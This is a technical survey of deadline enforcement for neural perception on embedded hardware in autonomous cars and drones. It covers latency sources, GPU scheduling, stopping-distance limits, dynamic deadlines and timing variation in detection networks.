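# Deadline enforcement for neural perception on embedded hardware: early abort, adaptive resolution, frame dropping and watchdog restarts

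## Perception pipelines, deadlines and embedded processors

Self-driving cars, drones and many mobile robots perceive their surroundings by running neural networks on an onboard computer. The networks take in camera images or LiDAR sweeps (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses) and output the positions of people, vehicles, lanes and obstacles, which the machine uses to steer and brake. The computer has to be small and use little power, and it also runs other software, so some results arrive late and occasionally a component stops producing them. Deadline enforcement is the set of methods a system uses to detect and respond to these delays and stalls. Each response gives something up to save time: the system can stop the computation, accept a rougher answer, shrink or skip images, reuse an old result, or restart the stalled component.

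### From the camera to the brakes

Autoware is an open-source driving stack that many timing studies use. In a car that runs it, a sensor captures a frame, meaning a single reading such as a camera image or a LiDAR sweep. Preprocessing cleans the frame and converts it to the format the networks need. A detection network marks objects in the frame, and a tracker links them from one frame to the next, which gives the system a pedestrian's speed as well as her position. In parallel, localization works out where the car is. Planning uses all of this to produce a path, control turns the path into steering and braking commands, and the car's internal network carries those commands to the steering and brake actuators.

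He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, put timestamps at the boundaries of these steps on a full-scale vehicle. Their mean delays, in milliseconds, look like this:

| Step | Total | Passing messages between programs | The rest, chiefly computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 91 | 76 | 15 |
| Localization | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| Detection and tracking | 281 | 169 | 112 |
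| Planning | 119 | 112 | 7 |
| Sum | 522 | 369 | 152 |

Half a second is already a long delay, and it excludes both ends of the chain. Timing starts only when the sensor's driver software publishes the frame. A spinning LiDAR at ten sweeps a second takes 100 ms per sweep, so the oldest points in a sweep are 100 ms old before anything in the table begins.

The actuators at the other end of the pipeline also add latency. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) studies a car steered by a remote driver over a 5G link. The camera and the vehicle's actuation account for nearly 400 ms of the 500 ms end-to-end latency, with an estimated 270 ms for the steering alone. Brakes also take time to build up force. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models this as a first-order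 lag, da/dt = (a_cmd − a)/τ, where a is the actual deceleration, a_cmd is the commanded deceleration and τ is the brake's time constant. Starting from zero, the car reaches 63% of the commanded deceleration after τ and 95% after 3τ.

The neural network's share of the total latency varies widely. On the toy-sized car in *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), inference (one run of a trained network on one input) took 2.5 ms out of a median 59.5 ms from capture to motor command. The worst frame took 308 ms. In *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software*, Betz, Wen and colleagues (2024) traced a chain through Autoware in simulation, from LiDAR localization to control, that included no detection network. The chain averaged 195 ms, of which 53 ms was computing, 8 ms was message passing and 134 ms was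 waiting.

The waiting comes from timers. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes Autoware's control step as running on a 30 ms timer, so a path that arrives just after a tick waits almost 30 ms.

The two Autoware measurements differ widely on message passing, probably because they divide the processing chain at different points and move different amounts of data. They agree that computing accounts for a little over a quarter of the delay, although Betz and colleagues found it was about half on a slower Arm computer. With large models, computing takes most of the delay. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) drove a full-scale car with a large driving model called DriveVA. Inference took 1.03 of the 1.50 seconds between reading the camera and finishing a plan, so a faster neural network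 would help that car far more than the toy one.

### Words for time

Latency is the time from the capture of a frame to the output or action based on it; inference latency is the part of that time spent running the network. The period is the interval between frames, which is 33 ms for a camera that takes 30 frames per second. Throughput is the number of results per second. The deadline is the latest time a result is still useful for control.

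A hypothetical detector processes five frames in 40, 41, 42, 43 and 120 ms, and each frame's deadline is 100 ms after capture. If no other step adds delay, the median latency is 42 ms and one frame misses its deadline. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) defines jitter as the longest response time minus the shortest, which here is 80 ms. Tail latency describes the slow end of the distribution, either as a high percentile (99 frames in 100 finish within the 99th percentile) or as the ratio of maximum to median, which here is 2.9. The mean is 57 ms, well below the deadline despite the miss. On the car He and Shi measured, the mean was 522 ms, the 99th percentile 1,037 ms and the maximum 1,418 ms. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in a hundred occurs every ten seconds on average.

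When a system works on several frames at once, its latency can't be calculated from its throughput alone. If six steps run in sequence, each on its own processor and each taking 33.3 ms, the first step works on a frame captured five periods after the one in the sixth step. The system outputs a result every 33.3 ms, or 30 frames a second, but each frame takes 6 × 33.3 = 200 ms to pass through all six steps, a delay that a frame-rate counter doesn't measure. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres in that time.

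A queue causes the same problem on a single processor. A detector that takes 33.3 ms per frame can keep pace with a camera running at 30 frames per second, but if five frames are already waiting, it never clears the backlog. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of delay in *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception*. When they sent 30 images a second to three networks, a notable share of the images were 10 to 15 frames out of date when processing began, a delay of a third to half a second before any inference.

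Data age is the age of the sensor data behind a result when the result is used. It exceeds latency because a result stays in use until the next one replaces it. In the six-step example, the data is 200 ms old on arrival and 233 ms old just before its replacement. The difference was much larger for Huang and colleagues, with a latency of 1.50 seconds and a median age of 2.26 seconds for the image behind the plan in use. This is consistent with a new plan arriving about every 1.5 seconds, since the image would then typically be half that interval older than when the plan arrived.

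A related quantity is reaction time, which *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) measures from an outside event to the first response to it. A pedestrian who steps out just after the shutter closes does not appear until the next frame, so the worst reaction time in the six-step example is also 233 ms.

Hard, firm and soft deadlines differ in the consequences of a miss. Missing a hard deadline even once counts as a system failure, as when an airbag fires late. With a firm deadline, a late result is worthless, but the system survives an occasional miss. With a soft deadline, a late result loses value as time passes, as on a navigation display. A single camera frame usually has a firm deadline, since another frame is on its way. But a long run of misses leaves the car driving without current information, so the deadline for getting some usable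 result is effectively hard.

Yano and Azumi argue that rare deadline misses cannot be ruled out on the processors these cars need, which is why driving stacks keep an emergency stop in reserve. They add that the whole chain needs its own deadline, since it can be late even when every step is on time. That deadline depends largely on speed and stopping distance. It is a separate question whether anyone can prove that a computation will always meet the deadline, rather than measure that it has so far.

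### Slow, hung or wrong

Until a timeout expires, a slow component looks the same from outside as one that has hung and will never deliver a result, and the length of the timeout is a guess. Sinha and colleagues ran a small image classifier whose median time was 0.83 ms. With unrelated programs loading the computer's other processor cores, one run took 98 ms. A watchdog with a 10 ms timeout, about 12 times the median, would have treated the working network as hung.

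A third kind of failure is output that arrives on time but is wrong, which timing checks do not detect. The message-passing software that He and Shi built separately checks whether the sender is running with a heartbeat signal, the order of frames with sequence numbers, and whether the data is intact with an optional checksum. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian still passes all three checks. In field trials by Huang and colleagues, for example, a driving model called LTF finished a 143-metre route on all five trips, with plans that were 0.80 seconds old at the median. After extra training on local data, its plans were nearly the same age, at 0.83 seconds, but it drifted out of its lane on both trips.

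### The processors on board

*Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications using Fine-grained, Multi-XPU Abstraction* (Han, 2025) describes a typical embedded computer, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin. A single chip holds a 12-core CPU, a GPU, two deep learning accelerators and a few units for tasks such as scaling images. The GPU performs thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks because their computation is mostly large matrix multiplications.

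The deep learning accelerators are fixed-function circuits that run only neural networks. They are usually slower than the GPU, so developers tend to put every network on the GPU, which then becomes the bottleneck. Common robot software does little to prevent this because it schedules work only on the CPU and leaves the hardware to manage the queues for the other processors.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip with logic that engineers configure after manufacture. A circuit designed for one task can take the same number of clock cycles every time, but it takes a long time to develop. FPGAs often handle narrow tasks close to the sensor. For example, Sinha and colleagues use one to pack raw camera data for transfer to the GPU.

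The processors on an embedded chip usually share memory and a power budget, because separate memory, power supplies and cooling for each would add cost and weight and drain the battery. When the CPU copies a large point cloud, the GPU may therefore have to wait to read its network's weights from memory. The chip also lowers its clock speeds when it gets too hot, so the same network takes longer to run.

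Programs also compete for the GPU. In *VUDA* (2026), a network that labels every pixel of a street scene shared an Orin's GPU with a graphics program. Under ordinary time sharing, the network overran a 33.3 ms budget in 80% of runs, and in 62% after tuning. With half of the GPU's processing clusters reserved for the network, all 1,861 runs met the budget. That test used one moderate graphics load. When the graphics program drew as fast as it could, some runs exceeded the budget even with more of the GPU reserved.

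A GPU normally runs whatever work it has received to completion. For each frame, the CPU queues a series of kernels, small GPU programs that each do part of the network's work. The GPU works through the queue in order, and an ordinary program has no command for taking a kernel back, partly because thousands of threads are in progress at once and pausing them means saving the working data of each. *A Survey of Real-time Scheduling on Accelerator-based Heterogeneous Architecture* (2025) notes that most accelerators leave out the circuitry for this to save power and chip area. Setting a priority affects which work starts next but does not interrupt work already running. Nourai and Bastani (2026), in *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, report that urgent work on an AMD GPU waited 180 ms behind a 200 ms background job.

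*Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to halt a kernel and resume it later since the Pascal generation. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who call GPU execution non-preemptable, meaning that nothing can interrupt it. The difference is in what does the interrupting. The GPU's own scheduler gives separate programs turns and pauses a running kernel when its program's turn ends. In *Berth*, Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) measured turns of about 2 ms on a data-centre GPU. A tiny kernel competing with 61 ms kernels finished in 0.27 ms at the median and 2.26 ms at worst.

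Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *GCAPS* that Jetson boards rotate in the same way. They cite 50 to 750 microseconds for each switch and found no setting that lets a user change the turns. The rotation is fair and ignores urgency, so two busy programs each run at about half speed, and a 20 ms inference takes about 40 ms. A paused kernel later resumes and finishes, so even if a car decides to ignore a late frame, its GPU will usually keep processing it.

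### The available responses

The times below are rough and are for a system that handles 10 to 30 frames a second. The restart time is based on Betz and colleagues' measurements of 3.8 to 23 seconds for starting all of Autoware; a single small component can start faster.

| Response | What the system does | What it gives up | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Stops a computation that has missed its deadline or will miss it | The result for that frame | Under 1 ms to tens of ms, until kernels already submitted finish |
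| Early exit | Takes the network's answer from an intermediate layer | Accuracy, mostly on difficult scenes | A few ms, at the next exit point |
| Lower resolution | Feeds the network a smaller image | Detail, above all small and distant objects | One frame, 33–100 ms |
| Dropped frame | Discards a frame without processing it | Whatever was new in that frame | Well under 1 ms |
| Stale output | Publishes an earlier result again | Freshness | One control step, 10–30 ms |
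| Restart | Shuts a component down and starts it again | All its output in the meantime, and often its record of tracked objects | Seconds |

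## How long the vehicle can wait: where a deadline comes from

When a pedestrian steps into the road, the car keeps moving at full speed until its brakes take hold. At speed v, with a latency of L from the capture of the frame to the braking, it covers vL metres in that time. Braking at a steady deceleration a takes another v²/(2a) metres, so the stopping distance is

d = v²/(2a) + vL

The car stops in time if d is no greater than R, the distance at which perception first detects the pedestrian. Setting d = R and solving for L gives the longest latency the car can afford:

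L_max = R/v − v/(2a)

The first term is the time the car would need to reach the pedestrian without braking. The second is half the time it needs to brake to a halt, because a car that slows steadily averages half its starting speed. With moderate braking of 3.42 m/s², the formula gives these limits:

| Speed | Detected at 12 m | At 20 m | At 40 m | At 72 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s (25 km/h) | 0.69 s | 1.83 s | 4.69 s | 9.26 s |
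| 12 m/s (43 km/h) | none | none | 1.58 s | 4.25 s |
| 17 m/s (61 km/h) | none | none | none | 1.75 s |

"None" marks the cases where the braking distance alone is longer than the distance to the pedestrian. A faster computer can't make the car stop in time, so the car has to swerve or hit the pedestrian at reduced speed.

The limit covers the whole chain, so the network gets only the time the other steps leave. On the car that He and Shi timed, the mean delay of 522 ms would fit within the 0.69 seconds in the top left cell, but the 99th percentile of 1,037 ms would not. The brakes' time constant τ also lengthens the stopping distance, by about as much as adding τ to L would.

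These limits apply only to stopping for a stationary object. Steering needs fresher data, and simulated driving can collapse at a delay of only about 150 ms.

### Two detectors and a pedestrian

Detection range depends partly on the network, and the networks with the longest range tend to be slow. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) studied this trade-off with a real car and a replica pedestrian that moved out in front of it. It compared two sizes of one detector design, EfficientDet. The small, fast EDet2 detected the pedestrian from 40 m away and the large, accurate EDet6 from 72 m. *Programming Abstractions & Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalra, 2024) adds a third detector, a human driver and a middle speed. The values in the last column of the table are inferred.

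| | Stops from 7 m/s in | From 12 m/s | From 17 m/s | Implied response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDet2 | 7.66 m | 21.89 m | 43.43 m | 0.07 s |
| EDet4 | 8.71 m | 23.69 m | 45.98 m | 0.22 s |
| EDet6 | 11.14 m | 27.87 m | 51.89 m | 0.57 s |
| Human | 24.65 m | 51.02 m | 84.69 m | 2.5 s |

Two stopping distances are enough to calculate the deceleration a and the delay L. For EDet2, 7.66 = 49/(2a) + 7L and 43.43 = 289/(2a) + 17L, which gives a ≈ 3.42 m/s² and L ≈ 0.07 s. The other rows give the same deceleration, and the values reproduce the 12 m/s column to within about a centimetre. The deceleration also matches the 3.4 m/s² that American road designers conventionally assume for a human driver, along with a 2.5-second reaction time, so the distances probably come from this formula and not from braking tests.

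At 17 m/s the fast detector fails because the car needs 43.43 m to stop and the detector's range is only 40 m. By the inferred values, the car would still be doing almost 5 m/s when it reached the pedestrian. With the accurate detector the car needs 51.89 m to stop, which is within that detector's 72 m range. At 7 m/s the car stops in 11.14 m with the accurate detector, so the figures from Gog and colleagues don't support their conclusion that it must use the fast one if the pedestrian walks out 12 m ahead. The fast detector is necessary only when the pedestrian appears between 7.66 and 11.14 m away.

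The accurate detector takes half a second longer than the fast one but has 32 m more range. Below 64 m/s (230 km/h), the car travels less than 32 m in that half second, so at every legal speed the accurate detector leaves more room to stop for a pedestrian in plain view. The fast detector is better when something else limits the view, such as a parked truck. The pedestrian then becomes visible to both detectors at the same distance, and with the slower one the car travels an extra 3.5 m at 7 m/s, or 8.5 m at 17 m/s, before it can react.

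This may explain a contradiction in Kalra's dissertation. In a table caption, Kalra describes the fast models as safer at higher speeds, but in the text he chooses the accurate model at 17 m/s. The caption is correct for a hidden pedestrian, and the text is correct for a visible one.

The example also depends on gentle braking. If a car travelling at 17 m/s braked hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², it would stop in about 22 m with the fast detector and 30 m with the accurate one, so either detector would be fast enough.

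### Drones that swerve

A drone can often dodge an obstacle without slowing down. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a robot that crosses unknown, cluttered space as quickly as possible and never changes its forward speed. It avoids stationary obstacles by moving sideways, with a limited acceleration a. To clear an obstacle it has to shift by r, the combined radius of the two plus any safety margin. It accelerates sideways over the first half of that distance and brakes over the second half, and each half takes √(r/a). If the drone detects obstacles at range R, its highest safe speed is

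v_max = R / (L + 2√(r/a))

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) puts the earlier paper's sensor latencies into this formula, with a range of 2 m, a shift of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s². A single ordinary camera, at 26 ms, allows 3.38 m/s. An event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen, takes 7 ms and allows 3.49 m/s. Cutting the latency by almost three quarters raises the safe speed by only 3%, because the sideways move takes 566 ms in both cases. Doubling the range would double the speed. Latency matters more for an agile drone, and at 50 m/s² the same change of sensor raises the safe speed by 7%.

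The formula treats the drone as a point that can accelerate instantly in any direction, but a real quadrotor has to roll first. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) adds the time for this roll, 125 ms on the simulated drone, and computes the top speed for dodging a pole seen from 6 m. In theory, the drone could fly at 12.0 m/s with a mapping planner that took 65.2 ms to process each image, and at 13.5 m/s with the paper's own network, which took 10.3 ms. These processing times are for a desktop processor. On the drone's own computer, the network took 41.6 ms to produce a plan, which would lower the limit to about 12.6 m/s.

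In simulated tests with perfect depth data, the network never failed at speeds up to 7 m/s but succeeded in only 60% of runs at 10 m/s. Loquercio and colleagues attribute the failures to imperfect predictions, since one wrong action at high speed can cause a crash. With realistic depth data, the mapping planner failed completely at 5 m/s and above. It needed two or three observations to add an obstacle to its map, so its effective latency was far longer than 65.2 ms. A deadline derived from one clean detection is therefore too long for a system that needs several.

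Mandaokar and Rinner also extend the analysis to obstacles moving towards the drone, which reduce its maximum safe speed by the obstacle's own speed. Their radar system took about 14 ms to process a frame, a median of 61 ms to decide that a track required evasion, and 330 ms for the manoeuvre itself. They conclude that sensing latency is not the limiting factor in fast avoidance.

A vehicle that detects obstacles from far enough away has many seconds to react. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. It can reliably track an aircraft that spans 14 pixels, which for two test aircraft meant ranges of 287 m and 525 m. In a head-on approach, those ranges left 14.35 and 13.12 seconds to react. A system that used images half as wide would detect the aircraft at half the distance and lose about seven of those seconds, far more than faster computation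 could save.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

So far perception has been working, though perhaps slowly. Carmakers use a related limit for the case where something breaks. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the definition from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Within that time the vehicle's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it. In a safety manual for its chips, Texas Instruments separates the longest time a mechanism needs to detect a fault from the reaction that brings the system to a safe state. The requirement is then

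detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and its detector hangs just as a pedestrian comes into view 40 m ahead. Without intervention, the car hits her after 3.33 seconds. To stop short of her, it has to begin braking within 1.58 seconds. A watchdog, an independent timer that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive, might have a timeout of half a second. That leaves 1.08 seconds to send an emergency command and build up brake force. The car can't wait for a full restart before braking, since Betz and colleagues found that starting all of Autoware took at least 3.8 seconds.

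The interval in this example could arguably be 3.33 seconds, which ends at the impact, or 1.58 seconds, which ends when braking can no longer prevent it. An engineer who used the longer interval could approve a system that begins braking after three seconds, too late to avoid hitting her. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* describes this as a general weakness of industry practice, which can record when a fault occurs but relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. The standard also requires engineers to divide the interval, but *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that the standard offers very little guidance on how.

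### Deadlines that follow the scene

A fixed deadline has to suit a car that can wait seconds at one moment and has no time to spare at another. To see how much the best choice of detector varies in practice, Gog and colleagues cut 12 recorded real-world drives into two-second pieces and found the EfficientDet model with the highest accuracy on each piece after allowing for its run time. The best model changed from drive to drive and within a single drive.

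D3, short for Dynamic Deadline-Driven, is a scheme in which a policy keeps adjusting the deadline. The policy receives the state of the scene, such as the distance to obstacles, and computes a deadline for the whole chain from sensor to command. It then divides that time among the components, using stored measurements of the accuracy and running time of each component's available versions. Each component selects a version that fits its share. If a component still overruns, ERDOS, the software that implements D3, runs a handler for the missed deadline. The policy is notified of the miss and can change later deadlines. After several misses, it can command the car to brake or pull over.

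In a hypothetical example, the policy allows 400 ms in total on a quiet road and gives 270 ms of that to detection. EDet6 fits because it runs in 262 ms on the researchers' computer. When a pedestrian appears, the policy cuts the total to 200 ms and detection's share to 100 ms, so the detector switches to a smaller model, perhaps EDet2, which runs in 20 ms. EDet2 is less accurate, with a mean average precision (a standard detector score from 0 to 100) of 39.6, compared with 51.7 for EDet6.

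The policy takes time to run, so it has a deadline of its own. If it misses that deadline, the car falls back to a simple safe manoeuvre. In a 35 km drive, running the mechanism with an empty policy added a median of 0.9 ms to the response time. The policy also gets its information about the pedestrian from the perception system it controls, so the frame in which she first appears runs under the old, longer deadline. The exception is when the policy has already shortened the deadline because of the car's speed or surroundings.

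Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, ran into a similar problem with a different rule. Their deadline is the shortest time in which a vehicle could travel a fixed distance λ if it accelerated as hard as it can:

deadline = (−v + √(v² + 2λa)) / a

Here a is the vehicle's maximum acceleration. With λ = 20 m and a = 2.5 m/s², the deadline is 1.66 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.77 seconds at 25 m/s. The rule suits trucks that follow each other at a fixed gap, and it doesn't account for braking distance. Yi and colleagues use the spare time to slow the processor down, which in their experiments saved up to 46.4% of the energy on average compared with a fixed deadline. When the deadline lengthens, their system switches to the new one without missing any deadlines. In traffic, a deadline usually shortens because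 the situation has just become more dangerous. Some extra delay is then unavoidable because the components can't all change pace at once, and the designer has to reserve a margin for it.

### Fifty kilometres in simulation

Gog and colleagues tested D3 by driving Pylot, their own self-driving software, through 50 km of difficult scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. They compared four ways of timing the components. The periodic method relies on estimates of worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a computation can take.

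| Method | How it times the components | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Runs each at a fixed interval long enough for its worst case | 78 |
| Data-driven | Runs each when all its inputs have arrived | 36 |
| Static deadlines | Enforces the best single deadline for the whole drive | 34 |
| Dynamic deadlines | Lets the policy change the deadline with the scene | 25 |

The paper's headline figure is a 68% reduction in collisions, from 78 to 25. Most of that reduction comes from moving from periodic to data-driven execution, not from deadlines. That move alone cuts collisions from 78 to 36. Enforcing a well-chosen fixed deadline removes another 2, and varying the deadline cuts the remaining 34 to 25, a further 26% reduction. If collisions were independent chance events, luck could easily explain the drop from 34 to 25, but not the drop from 78 to 36. However, the comparison between fixed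 and varying deadlines favors the fixed one, because the researchers chose the fixed deadline that did best on this same drive.

Two staged scenarios show more clearly why the deadline should vary. In the first, a truck hides a person until they step into the car's lane 20 m ahead. At 12 m/s the car can't stop in that distance and has to swerve. In the second, the car must stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam and can't swerve because the next lane is full. The table gives the speed at impact in m/s, where zero means the car avoided the collision.

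| Deadline | Person behind truck, driving at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, driving at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 |
| 250 ms | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 400 ms | 6.6 | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 | 0 |
| Dynamic | 0 | 0 |

No fixed deadline handles both scenes. The person behind the truck requires a fast reaction, and the motorcycle requires a detector good enough to recognise it from a distance. The shortest deadline fails in both, because its detector detects the person only from 12 m away. At the highest speeds tested, dynamic deadlines also failed to prevent the collisions, and the impacts were slightly faster than with the best fixed deadline for each scene. The car hit the person at 8.7 m/s, compared with 7.4 m/s under a 200 ms deadline, and the motorcycle at 6.8 m/s, compared with 5.8 m/s under a 400 ms deadline.

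All of these collisions happened in a simulator. Gog and colleagues wrote the policy as a baseline to show the mechanism working and did not aim to design a good one. The policy adds the current run time to the time needed to receive eight sensor readings, which are enough to predict where other road users are heading. It uses this total and the car's speed to estimate the stopping distance, then sets the deadline by how close the car would end up to them. Eight readings from a camera at 30 frames a second take about a quarter of a second, about as long as the slowest detector's run. In the 50 km drive, only the detector adapted to shorter deadlines.

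The tests also used two Titan RTX cards, desktop GPUs that draw up to 280 watts each, compared with about 60 watts for a complete Jetson AGX Orin embedded computer. Even the small network that Loquercio and colleagues flew took 38.9 ms on an older Jetson, compared with 2.4 ms on a desktop GPU. On an embedded computer, the accurate detectors might miss every deadline in the table, and the best fixed deadline would probably be different.

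### When a rough answer on time is better

Designers can defend a fast, less accurate network on the grounds that a rough answer on time beats an accurate one that comes too late. The argument has four premises:

1. The accurate answer would arrive after the last moment at which the machine could act on it.
2. The rough answer would arrive before that moment.
3. The rough answer includes the fact that matters, such as a person in the lane.
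4. Acting on its mistakes does less harm than waiting would.

With a 200 ms deadline, all four seem to hold for the person behind the truck. The detector sees the person as soon as they are visible, the car swerves in time, and every slower setting leads to a crash.

The accurate answer often arrives in time, though. At 7 m/s, a car using the slow detector still stops before reaching a pedestrian 12 m ahead. For the drone with 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a sensor that responds 19 ms sooner barely changes the safe speed, so it wouldn't justify giving up any accuracy. The stopping formula gives the deadline before anyone chooses a network, so a designer can check whether the accurate network meets it.

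A rough answer can also arrive in time but miss the obstacle. This happens with the 125 ms setting and the person behind the truck, and with EDet2 at 17 m/s. A fast network may compensate by making more attempts. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), which presents a small network for estimating motion in a drone's camera images, models the delay before the drone acts as N × (time per inference) + (delay from the drone's own dynamics), where N is the number of inferences needed for a reliable detection. In this model, a faster network that detects an obstacle only 70% of the time raises the theoretical top speed from about 9 to about 16 m/s.

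If misses are independent, two attempts with a 70% detection rate each find the obstacle 91% of the time, and three find it 97% of the time. But real misses tend to repeat, because whatever hid the obstacle in one frame usually hides it in the next. The motorcycle in the traffic jam is partly hidden for many consecutive frames, and the fast detectors that miss it once will probably keep missing it until the car is close. More attempts help when random noise causes the misses, but do little when the object is too small or too well hidden for the network to detect.

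The experiments provide the least evidence about the harm that detection mistakes cause. A rough detector may also report people who aren't there, and a car that brakes hard for them risks being hit from behind. Gog and colleagues record collisions and impact speeds, so a system that braked or swerved needlessly without hitting anything would look as safe in their results as one that drove smoothly.

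## Why inference runs late, and what can be guaranteed about its timing

A trained neural network usually performs the same number of multiplications for every image of a given size, but its running time still varies. Some of the surrounding work depends on the scene, other programs compete for the processors and memory, the chip slows down when it gets hot, and the operating system can delay the program that starts each inference.

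Liu, Wang and Shi measured this variation in networks common in driving systems (*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, 2022). The range in the table is the slowest run minus the fastest.

| Network | Task | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeplabv3 | Labelling every pixel | 149 ms | 19 ms |
| YOLOv3 | Detecting objects | 173 ms | 57 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | Detecting objects | 413 ms | 128 ms |
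| PINet | Detecting lanes | 127 ms | 263 ms |
| LaneNet | Detecting lanes | 82 ms | 282 ms |

LaneNet finished within 160 ms in more than 95% of its runs, but its slowest run took 340 ms. A designer who reserves 340 ms for every frame leaves more than half of that time unused on nearly all frames.

### Scenes that take more work

Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then examines each one, so a crowded street requires more computation. YOLOv3 scores a fixed number of candidate boxes in a single pass, whatever the image shows. Liu, Wang and Shi compared the number of detected objects with the time for post-processing, the step that turns a network's raw output into a list of objects. The correlation was 0.98 for Faster R-CNN and 0.43 for YOLOv3, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. Post-processing usually ran on the CPU, so a faster GPU would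 not have shortened it.

Lane detectors also begin with candidates, which are pixels that might belong to a lane marking. Adding artificial rain to the images reduced PINet's mean time from 229 ms with no rain to 190 ms in the heaviest rain, because the network found fewer candidates. A drop in latency can therefore mean that a network is detecting less. An image of random noise slowed PINet down, and attackers can design inputs to exploit this effect.

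Some systems run a second network on each object that the first one finds. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a traffic-sign reader of this kind, built on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. Each sign added about 20 ms, so a junction with five signs would add 100 ms, during which a 30-frame-per-second camera takes three more images. With LiDAR, the amount of computation often depends on how many small cells of 3D space contain points. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that this number changes with traffic and weather.

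Later steps slow down too. Gog and colleagues tested three object trackers in simulation, and all took longer as the number of vehicles and pedestrians rose. Some networks that predict where other road users will go have a running time proportional to how far ahead they predict, and a faster car needs predictions further ahead.

The same researchers analysed data from Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system that had driven more than 108,000 miles. The 99th-percentile response time of its perception was 3.3 times the mean. They traced the delay to the traffic-light detector, which uses the map and the car's position to choose a camera and then runs several networks on each possible light. Its running time depended on which camera it chose and how many lights were in view. The slow frames also kept the processors busy, so Apollo dropped some incoming sensor messages.

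These delays tend to come when traffic is heavy. *COLA* (2023) found that Apollo's prediction and planning slowed down in bursts as traffic varied, and *ADPerf* (2025) found that latency rose with the number of detections in both Apollo and Autoware. *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found in measurements from real driving that LiDAR perception latency depended more on nearby obstacles than on distant ones, so a car may get its slowest results when it has the least room to stop.

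### Competition for processors and memory

Programs that never use the GPU can still slow a network down by competing for the memory that the CPU and GPU share. *Ripple* (2026) measured this contention from the CPU side of NVIDIA's GB10 chip. A CPU program read about 150 gigabytes per second while the GPU's data fitted in the GPU's own cache, and about 85 once that data spilled into shared memory. Under a steady stream of GPU traffic, the average wait for a single read rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds, although the CPU's clock had not slowed.

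Cameras and USB devices can also stall a network running on the GPU, even when average memory bandwidth is sufficient, because they write to memory in bursts and often have priority over other traffic. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), another survey, reports that networks that generate robot movements can slow from about 30 runs per second to between 6 and 12 under a realistic sensor load.

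CPU cores are another limit. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that the time to prepare and launch work roughly doubled once the number of inference programs exceeded half the number of CPU cores. Some safety measures add to the load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes international guidance that proposes running several different networks on the same input and letting them vote. Each extra network reduces the chance of a wrong answer, but it also makes delays more likely on a shared GPU.

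When Liu, Wang and Shi ran localization, YOLOv3 and Deeplabv3 together on one Jetson, the longest delay for a single network reached almost 4 seconds. Another program combined the three results for each image. It produced an output every 773 ms on average, but the longest gap was more than 10 seconds. Extra GPUs don't necessarily solve this. In 2026, Liu and colleagues gave each of three networks its own GPU, but the delay in combining the results was still far larger than variation in the individual networks' timing could explain, because of the queue of outdated images described earlier.

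### Heat

A short test can finish before the chip is hot enough to slow down. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran a model that interprets images and text on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi. The chip began to lower its clock speed after 14 to 17 minutes, and by the end of the session the model's output rate had fallen by about 24%. The temperature of a Jetson in the same study levelled off below 65 °C, though its GPU clock still varied between 816 and 1,020 MHz.

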